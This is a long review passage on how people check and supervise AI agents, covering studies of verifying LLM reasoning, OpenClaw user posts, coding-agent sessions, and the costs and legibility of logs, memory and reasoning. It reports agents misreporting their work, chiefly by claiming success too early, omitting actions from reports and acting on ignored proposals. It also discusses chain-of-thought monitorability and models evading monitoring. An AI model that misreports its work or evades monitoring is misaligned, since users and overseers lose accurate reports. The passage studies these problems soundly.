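
Long reasoning is tiring to check. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described it as repetitive and poorly structured, and had trouble following it when the model corrected itself or jumped ahead. Some gave up trying to judge it from the text alone and searched the web.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better layout helps people verify an LLM's reasoning in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They gave each of 125 students ten solutions to grade-school maths problems, and nine of the ten contained a planted error. One group read plain text. The others used interactive versions that showed the same reasoning as highlighted steps, lines of code or a graph, with a summary of the problem beside it.

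| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Someone who marked every solution as incorrect would have scored 90%, so the verdicts don't show that people could separate good reasoning from bad. Identifying the faulty step is better evidence, because people can't do that just by assuming a solution is wrong. The three interactive formats did not differ significantly in correct verdicts, so the highlighting and summaries may have mattered more than the graph. The paper also gives identical test statistics for verdicts, faulty steps and response times, which looks like a copying error and is another reason to repeat the study.

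In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), fifty participants compared six formats for presenting a model's reasoning, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem divided into smaller ones. They preferred the plans and the divided problems, but were better at noticing and locating planted errors in the plain steps. The formats they preferred also led them to mistake correct reasoning for wrong more often, and to have high trust in the reasoning but little willingness to check it.

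The two studies are compatible because Zhou and colleagues made the same steps easier to navigate, while Lim and colleagues compared different ways of organizing the reasoning. A plan can look orderly even when one of its steps is wrong. Similarly, a plausible sequence of actions reassured people checking Magentic-UI.

Visual displays of reasoning don't always help people understand it or judge the answers. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw reasoning, compared with 16 and 17 with two visual displays, though the questions were easy. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) combined reasoning from several models and found that people understood it about equally well whether they saw a graph (82% comprehension), separate attempts with a vote count (82%) or a debate (79%).

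### Trust and satisfaction

People can like a display of reasoning even if it doesn't show how the model produced its answer. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a habit and a difficult feeling with a chatbot. Before each reply, some saw a five-second "thinking" message about emotional support, some saw one about expertise, and others saw none. The chatbot followed the same instructions for its advice in every group.

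Participants found the chatbot warmer and more empathic when it displayed the supportive messages, and more competent and trustworthy when it displayed the ones about expertise. When it displayed no messages, they described it as unengaging and less warm. The messages contained only statements of intent, such as a promise to rely on evidence-based strategies, and no reasoning that anyone could check. The results suggest why companies might show a "thinking" panel, but the study measured impressions rather than accuracy, so it doesn't establish whether users should rely on one.

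Cox and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which people were most satisfied with references after the answer, ahead of step-by-step reasoning or no explanation. They also cite Pang and colleagues, who found that people felt more confident and in control when they could inspect and edit a model's reasoning. References have another advantage for an agent's user, because they point to something outside the model's own account.

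### How far the results apply to agents

Few of these studies involve agents, and none compared how many of an agent's wrong actions people caught with and without seeing its reasoning. In the closest study, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a redesigned trace made people faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares physicians' responses to a version of GPT-o3 that used tools and one that didn't. Overreliance was similar, at 23.9% with tools and 27.4% without. Rejection of correct output was 4.6% with tools and 52.9% without. The study counted an output as trusted only if the physician ranked it first, so a correct answer could count as rejected because the physician preferred another one. The difference in rejection rates may therefore overstate the benefit of visible tool use. The physicians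 were also judging clinical advice, not actions that an agent had already taken.

In the user study for *ReUseIt* (2025), a system for automating web tasks, two participants' comments suggested that trust can collapse when an agent misreports what it did. Two people are too few to show how often users would notice such misreporting.

The difficulty with missing steps probably applies to agents too, and may be worse, because an agent's reasoning refers to pages and emails that the user may not have seen, whereas someone checking a maths solution has the whole problem in front of them. A fluent explanation from an agent can probably also pull users away from what they know, because errands depend heavily on personal circumstances. Raw reasoning helped people accept correct work on the exam problems, but it is less certain to do so with agents, because the working in those problems was self-contained.

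An agent's result can be correct even when its reasoning contains a mistake. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on valid maths reasoning still produced invalid reasoning alongside 31.6% of their correct answers to the hardest problems. The paper tests whether the written steps are valid, not whether they reflect how the model actually computed its answer. A user who sees the wrong date for a clinic appointment in an agent's reasoning should therefore check which date the agent submitted before calling the clinic to change it.

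## How people supervise personal agents day to day

The people in these experiments read an agent's work or reasoning because researchers showed it to them, whereas OpenClaw users at home decide for themselves whether to open a log. The best evidence of what users do on their own comes from their Reddit posts about OpenClaw, and from interviews and usage data on software developers, whom researchers have studied far more than other users.

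### How Ma and colleagues coded the posts

Ma and colleagues searched Reddit for posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names between 31 January and 26 April 2026. They found about 1.1 million, nearly all of them comments. A language model discarded anything that wasn't clearly an account of the writer's own experience, which left 187,479. GPT-5 mini then labelled each one with the main value at stake (such as privacy or affordability), the part of the agent it concerned, and whether the writer described the value as met. It also labelled any consequence the writer mentioned, such as saved time or extra checking. The main analysis covers the 73,093 with usable labels, of which 44,767 mention a consequence.

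The label "not met" also covers values that were threatened or that the writer merely asked for, so a request for a clearer log counts the same as a complaint that the log didn't show a serious failure.

In a test on 50 posts, the screening caught 78% of the genuine first-hand accounts, and 90% of the posts it kept were genuine. Six people then checked the model's value and consequence labels on 400 posts, and accepted 94% of the value labels and 96% of the consequence labels. But they saw the model's label before deciding, and leaving the box blank counted as accepting it. The researchers had also used these 400 posts to refine the categories. On a measure that gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, the scores fell to 0.64 for values and 0.60 for consequences, where 1 is perfect. The figures for common categories are therefore more reliable than those for rare ones.

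Some advertising may also have got through. In two of the paper's sample quotations, the writers praise a product they both call "Run Lobster (OpenClaw)". One says it saves hours of work each week, and the other praises it as a replacement after three failed installations.

### What users want to see and approve

Ma and colleagues sorted their 21 values into six groups. One group, Reviewability, covers whether users can see, approve and answer for what the agent does. It combines transparency, meaningful human control, accountability and informed consent. The paper's percentages imply that about 7,100 posts, or one in ten, fall into this group. Half of these posts are about either ways to see what the agent did, such as logs, or points where the user can step in, such as approvals.

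Users described these values as met in 53.9% of the Reviewability posts, almost the same as the 54.6% for all posts. The figure was 77.3% for the group about pursuing one's own goals while the agent does the work. Across all posts, people were more often satisfied with approvals and similar controls (67.7%) than with logs and other ways of seeing what had happened (56.4%).

One satisfied user's single rule for outgoing messages was "nothing sends without a human". Another switched to an interface that showed tool calls and reasoning steps in one place and called it "a huge sanity saver". A third liked being able to check memory and inspect tool calls in the same app.

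Many of the complaints were about approval requests. One person's Mac Mini kept showing approval requests for things they had just told it to do, and they assumed they had set it up wrong. Another ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the requests never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorize each step by hand. Someone else's agent started a task and then sent no updates, so they couldn't tell whether it had finished.

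Ma and colleagues distinguish between gates, which are limits the user sets in advance; records, which the user reads afterwards; and requests, which the user has to answer during the run. They conclude that gates and records place little burden on users, but that users resent requests. These categories overlap, because a gate that requires approval before anything is sent produces a request every time the agent has something to send. The users quoted in the paper objected to requests that repeated a question they had already answered or that appeared where they couldn't respond.

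The quotations come from a much smaller sample than the percentages. One researcher read 40 excerpts from the Reviewability group, which is enough to show what kinds of complaints people make, but not how common each kind is.

### Satisfied with the work, unhappy with supervising it

Across all six groups, whether users described a value as met depended heavily on which consequence they mentioned.

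| What the post was about | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Whether the agent did the task, and how well | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and other resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Effort of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Exposure to risk | 1,026 | 10.7% |

Posts about the effort of supervision were mostly negative in every group. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that delegating always brings the burden of supervision, whatever controls the agent has.

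That conclusion goes further than the data. The category covers monitoring, checking and "babysitting", and people rarely post on Reddit about quick checks. Only about 4% of the posts with a consequence were about supervision. Each post had only one consequence, so the table doesn't show that the same people were happy with the work and unhappy about supervising it. The researchers counted posts rather than people, so someone who posted often counts many times.

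### What prompts people to look

People seldom seem to watch an agent while it works. The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and Passi rarely did, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. When the developers did notice trouble during a run, it was often from an indirect sign, such as the run taking unusually long. One developer found that the agent didn't recover after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

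In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed how four software engineers' attention changed as they used Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that copied data from one spreadsheet to another. All four were engaged during the planning, and three read the plan closely. Two looked around the room while Cline worked, and another said, "I'm not reading all of that."

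Once Cline had produced the right spreadsheet, none of the four engineers changed the code, and only the one who had noticed inconsistencies in the output looked further. Afterwards, none of them could say how many functions the script contained, which matters little if it works, but only two could explain what its first function did. Four people doing one simple task can't show how attentive people usually are, though the result fits with what the interviewed developers said.

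Users are more likely to step in after a bad result than while the agent is running. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection of coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, which has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions. Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work in 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. A language model identified the objections, and some were probably about preferences rather than mistakes.

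Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for breakdowns that became visible when the developer pushed back. A language model found 16,118 breakdowns, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. In 22.6% of the breakdowns, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. In a typical case, the agent said that a feature was finished and the developer, who could tell from the feature itself without needing the log, replied that it still didn't work.

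The 22.6% is a share of the problems that developers complained about, not the share of agents' reports that were false. The data don't include false reports that nobody noticed.

Tang and colleagues also report that 91.5% of visible resolutions required the developer to push back, though only 9.3% of the breakdowns had a visible resolution. The 91.5% figure doesn't measure how often agents correct themselves, because a problem entered the data only if the developer had objected to it. Mistakes that agents fixed before anyone complained would mostly be missing.

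The developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and Passi mostly worked for companies with generous budgets, and cost had little effect on how they supervised their agents. But OpenClaw users often pay for their own tokens, so a bill can prompt them to check what their agents are doing. One user discovered that they were paying for 48 heartbeat checks a day. Another said they couldn't see the cost "until the bill arrived".

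It makes sense to check more carefully after a failure. Tang and colleagues found that 52% of sessions had a breakdown when the previous session in the same project had one, compared with 34% when it did not. In the laboratory, though, people's extra care seemed to wear off after a single correct task.

### What people check first

Most of the developers started with what the agent had produced. One of them told Dhanorkar and Passi, "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" These developers looked through the changed files or ran the code, and opened other material if something seemed wrong.

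They also took shortcuts. Some judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests, or skimmed the agent's explanations and its summary of changes. When they didn't know a programming language or library well enough to judge the code, they tended to trust the agent. One person gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if the answers agreed.

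These shortcuts save time, but several depend on text the agent wrote. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often depart from their plans and leave most of their actions out of their reports. A user who reads only the plan and the closing message sees what the model wrote but none of the harness's records.

Developers were more careful when the consequences were greater. One read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

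Users seem to read logs mainly to find out what went wrong. One OpenClaw user expected to be "staring at logs quite a lot if issues pop up". In the dental errand, the user would probably open the log only after Sam asked when the appointment was.

There is even less evidence about memory. Ma and colleagues coded it as one of the parts of the agent, but they don't report how often people read what their agent had stored. Few people found the memory page in Xu and colleagues' mock app, even when they had a reason to look for it.

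### Setting things up to look less

Before a run begins, many people try to reduce how much they will need to check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions and 53% said they restricted what the agent could access. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%) or another AI tool (12%) to check the work. These figures are self-reported. Half of the developers also said it was hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

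OpenClaw users described similar precautions. One ran the agent on a rented server to keep it away from their own files, and another gave each agent its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the rest of the system. A third planned to use only local models for internal work. Some of the developers kept lists of things the agent must never delete, but others used the default settings and hadn't explored alternatives.

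Such limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't ensure that its work is correct. An agent that can access only the calendar and the clinic's website can still book an appointment for the wrong Thursday.

The best usage data on approvals comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Code. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarizes the study, use of automatic approval rises from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with at least 750. The interruption rate also rises, from 5% at around ten sessions to about 9% for experienced users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says experienced users interrupt more when something seems unusual.

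One interpretation is that people stop checking every step as they gain experience and learn when to intervene, but there are other possible explanations. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, says that part of the change may come from users adjusting their settings. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning. Someone who approves every action also has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action instead.

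Users who interrupt an agent must have noticed something, but the interruption rate doesn't show what they were looking at. Neither Anthropic's published figures on approvals and interruptions nor those from *SWE-chat* show how often people open a log or a memory page. A company that runs an agent could presumably count these visits easily.

### People who aren't developers

It is hard to know how much of this applies to someone who uses an agent for errands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which gives them a lot of practice at noticing when something is wrong. The median turn in Claude Code lasts 45 seconds, so a developer can often wait for the result. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight can't supervise it in the same way.

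Developers also have better ways to check an agent's work. They can run tests, which don't exist for personal tasks such as booking a dental appointment. They can also compare the code before and after a change, and usually restore an earlier version.

Some of the OpenClaw posts came from people without technical skills, but they were still interested enough to try the agent in its first few months and write about it. Anyone who gave up during installation never had a run to supervise. In the group of posts about who can use OpenClaw, users described the value as met only 42.8% of the time, the lowest of the six groups. When those posts were about the effort of supervision, the figure was 10.3%. Supervision may therefore be especially hard for people who already struggle with the software, though the low figure could also mean that frustrated users complain about everything.

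Ma and colleagues suggest interviews or diary studies that follow the same person from one run to the next. For the dental errand, a diary could show whether the user read the closing message, opened the log, or found out from Sam.

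## What inspection costs in time, tokens and accuracy

An agent's memory, log and reasoning all add overhead, but users bear much of it whether or not they ever open a record. If the dental agent reasons for 30 seconds before it chooses Thursday, hiding the text won't make the choice any faster. It helps to separate the overhead of using a function from that of recording it and that of making the record readable.

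| | Using it | Recording it | Making it readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Tokens at every model call | Disk space, and model calls to decide what to keep | Nothing for a text file; a model call for a generated summary |
| Actions | The time each tool takes | Milliseconds per call, and disk space | Reading time, or a model call to condense the log |
| Reasoning | Tokens and waiting time | Disk space | Reading time, and a model call if there is a summary |

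Only the last two columns show costs of inspection. The examples below use round prices and speeds to keep the arithmetic simple, since real ones vary by model.

### Memory

The harness sends the memory to the model with every call. Suppose an agent loads 4,000 tokens of memory, about 2,800 words, and makes 60 model calls in a run. The memory then adds 4,000 × 60 = 240,000 input tokens, which cost $0.48 at $2 per million.

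Caching can remove most of this cost. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its earlier work on that text. OpenAI discounts reused tokens by up to 95% and says caching also shortens the wait before a response starts. With the full discount, the first call costs $0.008 and the other 59 cost about $0.024 together, so the memory costs roughly 3 cents for the whole run. This assumes the text is still in the cache for every later call and the provider doesn't charge extra for storing it.

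The provider can reuse cached text only up to the first change. If the user corrects the line about Thursdays halfway through a session and the harness loads the new version, the provider has to process everything after the correction again. In this example, that costs a cent or two once, too little to justify leaving a wrong memory in place. In OpenClaw, the `/status` command shows how many tokens came from the cache, if the provider reports it.

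Limiting the size of memory also limits its cost. OpenClaw's default cap of 60,000 characters for all automatically loaded files is roughly 15,000 tokens of English. Loading that much on each of 60 calls would use 900,000 tokens and cost $1.80 before caching. OpenJarvis leaves memory off by default and inserts at most 2,048 tokens when the user turns it on, according to Chen and colleagues. At that limit, the same 60 calls would cost about 25 cents. A memory of 4,000 tokens is not unusually large, since the simulated session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window* begins with 4,200 tokens of instructions that the user never sees.

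OpenClaw can also leave memory out of the prompt until the model uses a tool to read it. In sessions that run through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model normally gets only a short pointer to `MEMORY.md`. This saves tokens when the memory isn't needed, and it helps with inspection because each read appears in the log as a tool call. However, the model may fail to read the memory when it's relevant.

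Giving up on slow searches also saves time. OpenClaw allows one second for automatic recall of project memories. If the search takes longer, the agent continues without them and the harness logs the skipped recall. When an answer doesn't use a relevant fact that is in memory, the user may need this log entry to understand why.

Deciding what to remember also uses tokens. Before OpenClaw condenses a long conversation, it runs a silent turn to save facts, using the session's own model and a private copy of the conversation. If that copy contained 150,000 tokens, the turn would cost 30 cents before any caching discount, and the user would see only the notes it produced.

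### When more memory makes answers worse

Keeping an agent's memory short saves tokens and may also make its answers more accurate. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (Ai, 2026) cites a study in which models answered questions using retrieved passages. Passages that ranked highly in the search but didn't contain the answer made the models less accurate. The paper also cites work which found that models used information best near the beginning or end of their context and worst in the middle. These studies tested document retrieval, so they only suggest what might happen with an agent's notes about its user.

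Chen and colleagues provide more direct but mixed evidence. With a Qwen model, turning memory on raised the share of appropriate actions from 53% to 65% in Hermes and from 55% to 60% in OpenJarvis. It also made the agents less likely, by 24 and 12 percentage points respectively, to ask about something the user had already agreed to, which saves the user time. But the agents also became more likely to carry out proposals the user had ignored.

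Adding more to memory could make an assistant more likely to act on proposals the user had ignored. Supplementing the memory system Mem0 with the full content of the assistant's proposals raised the rate for the Qwen model from 26% to 53%. The extra text included what the assistant had suggested, but not whether the user had agreed.

### Logs and approvals

Writing a log adds very little delay. Nian and colleagues reported a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, which included checking the action as well as recording it. At that rate, the delay would be less than a tenth of a second over the ten calls of the dental errand and about half a second over a run of 60 calls.

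Logs also take up little storage if they contain only text. If each of 60 calls adds 4,000 characters, a run takes up about 240 kilobytes, and a run every day for a year takes up less than 90 megabytes. Screenshots need much more space. At half a megabyte each, 60 of them take up 30 megabytes, or about 11 gigabytes a year for daily runs. Most computers can still hold that much, but a company storing screenshots for millions of users has reason to delete them early, both to save space and to protect privacy.

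A stored log uses no tokens until a model reads it. If the user asks the agent to search its transcripts, or has a second model check the run, the relevant text has to go into that model's context window. Reading a 60,000-token log once would cost 12 cents at $2 per million tokens.

Waiting for the user's approval takes longer than anything the harness does. In the invented dental log, the errand takes 154 seconds, and 96 of those pass between the last calendar check and the call that needed approval. The delay may not matter if the user is doing something else, though the clinic could give the slot to another patient in the meantime.

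A late approval can also make the next call more expensive, because cached text expires. OpenClaw's *prompt caching* describes a default five-minute cache for Anthropic's models and an optional one-hour cache. If the user takes ten minutes to approve the new appointment, the five-minute cache will have expired. Processing a 30,000-token context again at full price would cost 6 cents.

OpenClaw can prevent this by sending a heartbeat every 55 minutes, which keeps the one-hour cache from expiring. This adds about 26 model calls a day, which are worth paying for only if the user comes back often enough to use the cache. Someone who answers an approval request once a day would probably do better to let it expire.

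### Reasoning costs the same when hidden

A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes 30 seconds to write 3,000 tokens of reasoning. If output costs $10 per million tokens, that reasoning costs 3 cents. The model has to write the reasoning before it can use it, so writing it takes the same computation whether the product shows, summarizes or hides it.

Having a second model summarize the reasoning adds a little cost and time. At the same prices, reading the 3,000 tokens would cost 0.6 cents and writing a 200-token summary another 0.2 cents. At the same speed, writing the summary would take two seconds, and the second model could process the early reasoning while the first was still writing the rest. The provider may pay some of this cost instead of the user.

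Reading takes far longer. The 3,000 tokens are about 2,100 words, which take more than eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If the user values their time at $20 an hour, that is about $2.80, more than ninety times the cost of generating the reasoning. The 200-token summary takes about half a minute to read. The time saved is the best argument for summaries, even though they can leave out the doubt that would have made the user check.

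Having a model reason less can save computation but may reduce accuracy. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites work in which more reasoning improved accuracy more than using a larger model did, on tasks with checkable answers. It also warns that a cap on reasoning gives less direct control over how much a model reasons than the setting implies. The paper's own experiments test whether longer reasoning reduces bias, and based on the results, it questions the comparison between a model's reasoning and careful human thought.

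For personal agents, the benefit of reasoning seems to depend on what information the model has. Chen and colleagues compared a DeepSeek model's sensitivity (its ability to tell accepted proposals from ignored ones) with reasoning off and on.

| What the model received | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation history | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Memories from LangMem | 0.17 | 0.23 |
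| Memories from MemOS | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Memories from A-Mem | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Proposals marked with the user's response | 0.43 | 0.73 |

Reasoning helped most when the model already had a record of how the user had responded. With two of the memory systems, the score fell. Some of the smaller changes may be chance, but the table gives little evidence that a user can make up for a poor memory by increasing the reasoning. Even without reasoning, marking the proposals raised the score more than reasoning did with any of the unmarked sources.

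### Does readable reasoning cost accuracy?

Developers might be able to make reasoning easier to follow by training models differently, but the models would lose some performance. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this loss a legibility tax in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The related term monitorability tax refers to the extra computation or lost performance that a developer accepts to keep a model's reasoning easy to monitor.

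Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths. When they rewarded the models only for correct answers, the solutions became longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

The researchers then tried a game between two models. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it played a helpful role, and with incorrect solutions when it played a "sneaky" one. The researchers then trained a new verifier on a set of solutions that included the prover's, and repeated the process over several rounds.

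After training, the prover solved many more problems than before, and people could judge its helpful solutions about as well as the ones it wrote before training. The tax is the difference in accuracy between this prover and the version rewarded only for correct answers, which solved more problems.

The method needs problems with known answers. An agent's errands are harder to score than school maths, since there is no answer key for which dental appointment suits someone best. The method also needs a verifier of the right size. It became unstable when the verifier was much too small, and the solutions became hard to read again when the two models were the same size. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge design flaws in the pilot study that tested whether people could spot the sneaky solutions.

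More recent work suggests that the loss of accuracy can be small. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, gave the first part of a model's reasoning to three other models. The original model received a larger reward the more often these listeners reached the same answer it had. The combined method then added separate training on correct answers, which did not directly train the reasoning text.

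The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for a Qwen model on four sets of reasoning problems. The last column shows the disclosure rate from the hint tests, which is the share of changed answers whose explanation credits the hint.

| Training | Accuracy | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Reasoning that others can follow | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% |
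| Combined method | 53.0% | 68.4% |

The combined method improved both accuracy and disclosure compared with the untrained model. But it included training on correct answers, so the fairer comparison is with the model trained only on those. Compared with that model, its accuracy was about one point lower and its disclosure score nearly five points higher. That looks like a good trade-off, but one of the four question sets had only 120 questions, so a two-point difference there is two or three answers. The researchers detected disclosure by searching for particular words and tested only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

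Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for the same trade-off in existing models. They collected 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 open models and gave a weaker model progressively longer portions of each.

Transfer utility = the weaker model's accuracy, averaged over all the portions

A high score means that the reasoning helps a less capable reader reach the answer long before the reasoning ends. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and score. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh out of 12 on this score. But Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first and was among the four most accurate, so an accurate model can also score high.

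Longer texts take more time to generate and read. Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, which all ranked in the top four for transfer, wrote between 3,783 and 4,767 tokens on average. Gemma-3-12B ranked seventh and averaged 686. At 100 tokens a second, the longer texts would take about 38 to 48 seconds to generate, compared with 7 for Gemma's. The longer texts were also more repetitive, which would hinder a human reader more than a model.

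The study used small language models as the weaker readers and gave them only reasoning from problems that all the large models had solved. It therefore doesn't show whether people would find these texts easier to follow, or how readable a model's reasoning is when the model gets the answer wrong.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning about simple questions of time, such as whether two events overlapped. They used DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and short correct reasoning produced by a program. A separate group of 25 people rated each kind.

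Training on the raw reasoning produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four, but people found that reasoning the hardest to understand, rating its mental demand at 4.65 out of 5, versus 2.31 to 2.92 for the others. The program's reasoning was the most readable, but the models learned least from it.

The study doesn't show that making reasoning readable lowers accuracy. The raw text was probably also longer and more varied than the program's output, and either difference could explain why models learned more from it. The study also tested what small models learn from reasoning, not what happens when a finished agent displays it. Summarizing the dental agent's reasoning for the user doesn't change the original text, so it doesn't change the agent's choice.

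Current models may not yet have to give up much readability in their reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) used a model to score reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly. The paper presents this as a measure of ordinary reasoning and calls for separate tests for models that try to evade monitoring. OpenAI reported a recent drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which is a reason to keep measuring.

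Users also risk spending tokens on readable text that doesn't explain the answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that extra computation improves performance, but that the visible text is often an imperfect report of the process. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) finds that the text gives a reasonable indication of which steps mattered when the answer is wrong, but hardly any when it is right. This is somewhat useful to users looking for mistakes, but they don't know in advance which answers are wrong.

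Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating how a model works out an answer from how it proves the answer correct, and Bhambri and colleagues recommend writing explanations specifically for users. The dental agent could reason in whatever way works best and then write: "The clinic offered Thursday 9:30 and Friday 11:00. I chose Thursday because my memory lists you as at home that day." This would avoid most of the accuracy lost by making the reasoning itself readable. The explanation would still be a self-report, but the user could check the two appointment times in the log.

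### The user's own time

For most errands, the user's time is worth more than the tokens. A simple formula shows whether delegating saves any:

Net saving = time to do it yourself − (instructing + reviewing + chance of error × repair time)

The formula leaves out the time the agent spends working, because the user can do something else meanwhile. Answering approval requests counts as reviewing.

In an example with invented figures, an agent does two tasks for a user. It compares the prices of aquarium passes, which would take the user 12 minutes, and it finds and books a weekend away for eight relatives, which would take the user two hours. The agent makes a mistake 30% of the time on each task, and a review catches half of the mistakes, close to the rate at which people rejected Magentic-UI's wrong answers.

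A mistake takes longer to repair if nobody notices it at first. In the aquarium example, the user needs 5 minutes to fix a mistake they catch before buying the passes, and 25 minutes to get a refund if they have already bought the wrong ones. The average is 15 minutes. In the weekend example, the two times are 10 minutes and three hours, which average 95 minutes.

| Minutes | Aquarium passes | Family weekend |
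|---|---|---|
| Doing it yourself | 12 | 120 |
| Instructing | 2 | 10 |
| Reviewing | 7 | 15 |
| Chance of error × repair time | 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 | 0.3 × 95 = 28.5 |
| **Net saving with review** | **−1.5** | **66.5** |
| Net saving without review | 12 − (2 + 0.3 × 25) = 2.5 | 120 − (10 + 0.3 × 180) = 56 |

Reviewing the aquarium task takes seven minutes and prevents an average of three minutes of repairs, which turns a small time saving into a small loss. Reviewing the weekend task takes 15 minutes and prevents 25.5 minutes of repairs, so that review is worth doing.

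A shorter review could make the aquarium task save time. If the user spent one minute comparing the agent's youth price with the one on the aquarium's website, and this caught just as many mistakes, the user would save 4.5 minutes overall. Tools that show users where to look can therefore be useful even if they don't help them find more errors. But a tool that makes users more confident about the errors they miss could make those errors take longer to fix.

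The chance of error is the hardest figure for a user to estimate. Someone who gives an agent the same errand every week gradually learns how often it fails and which part to check, and spends less time on instructions. For a new kind of task, a careful first review also helps the user decide how closely to check the next one, a benefit that is not included in the formula.

The formula also assumes that the user can repair the mistake, so it doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person.
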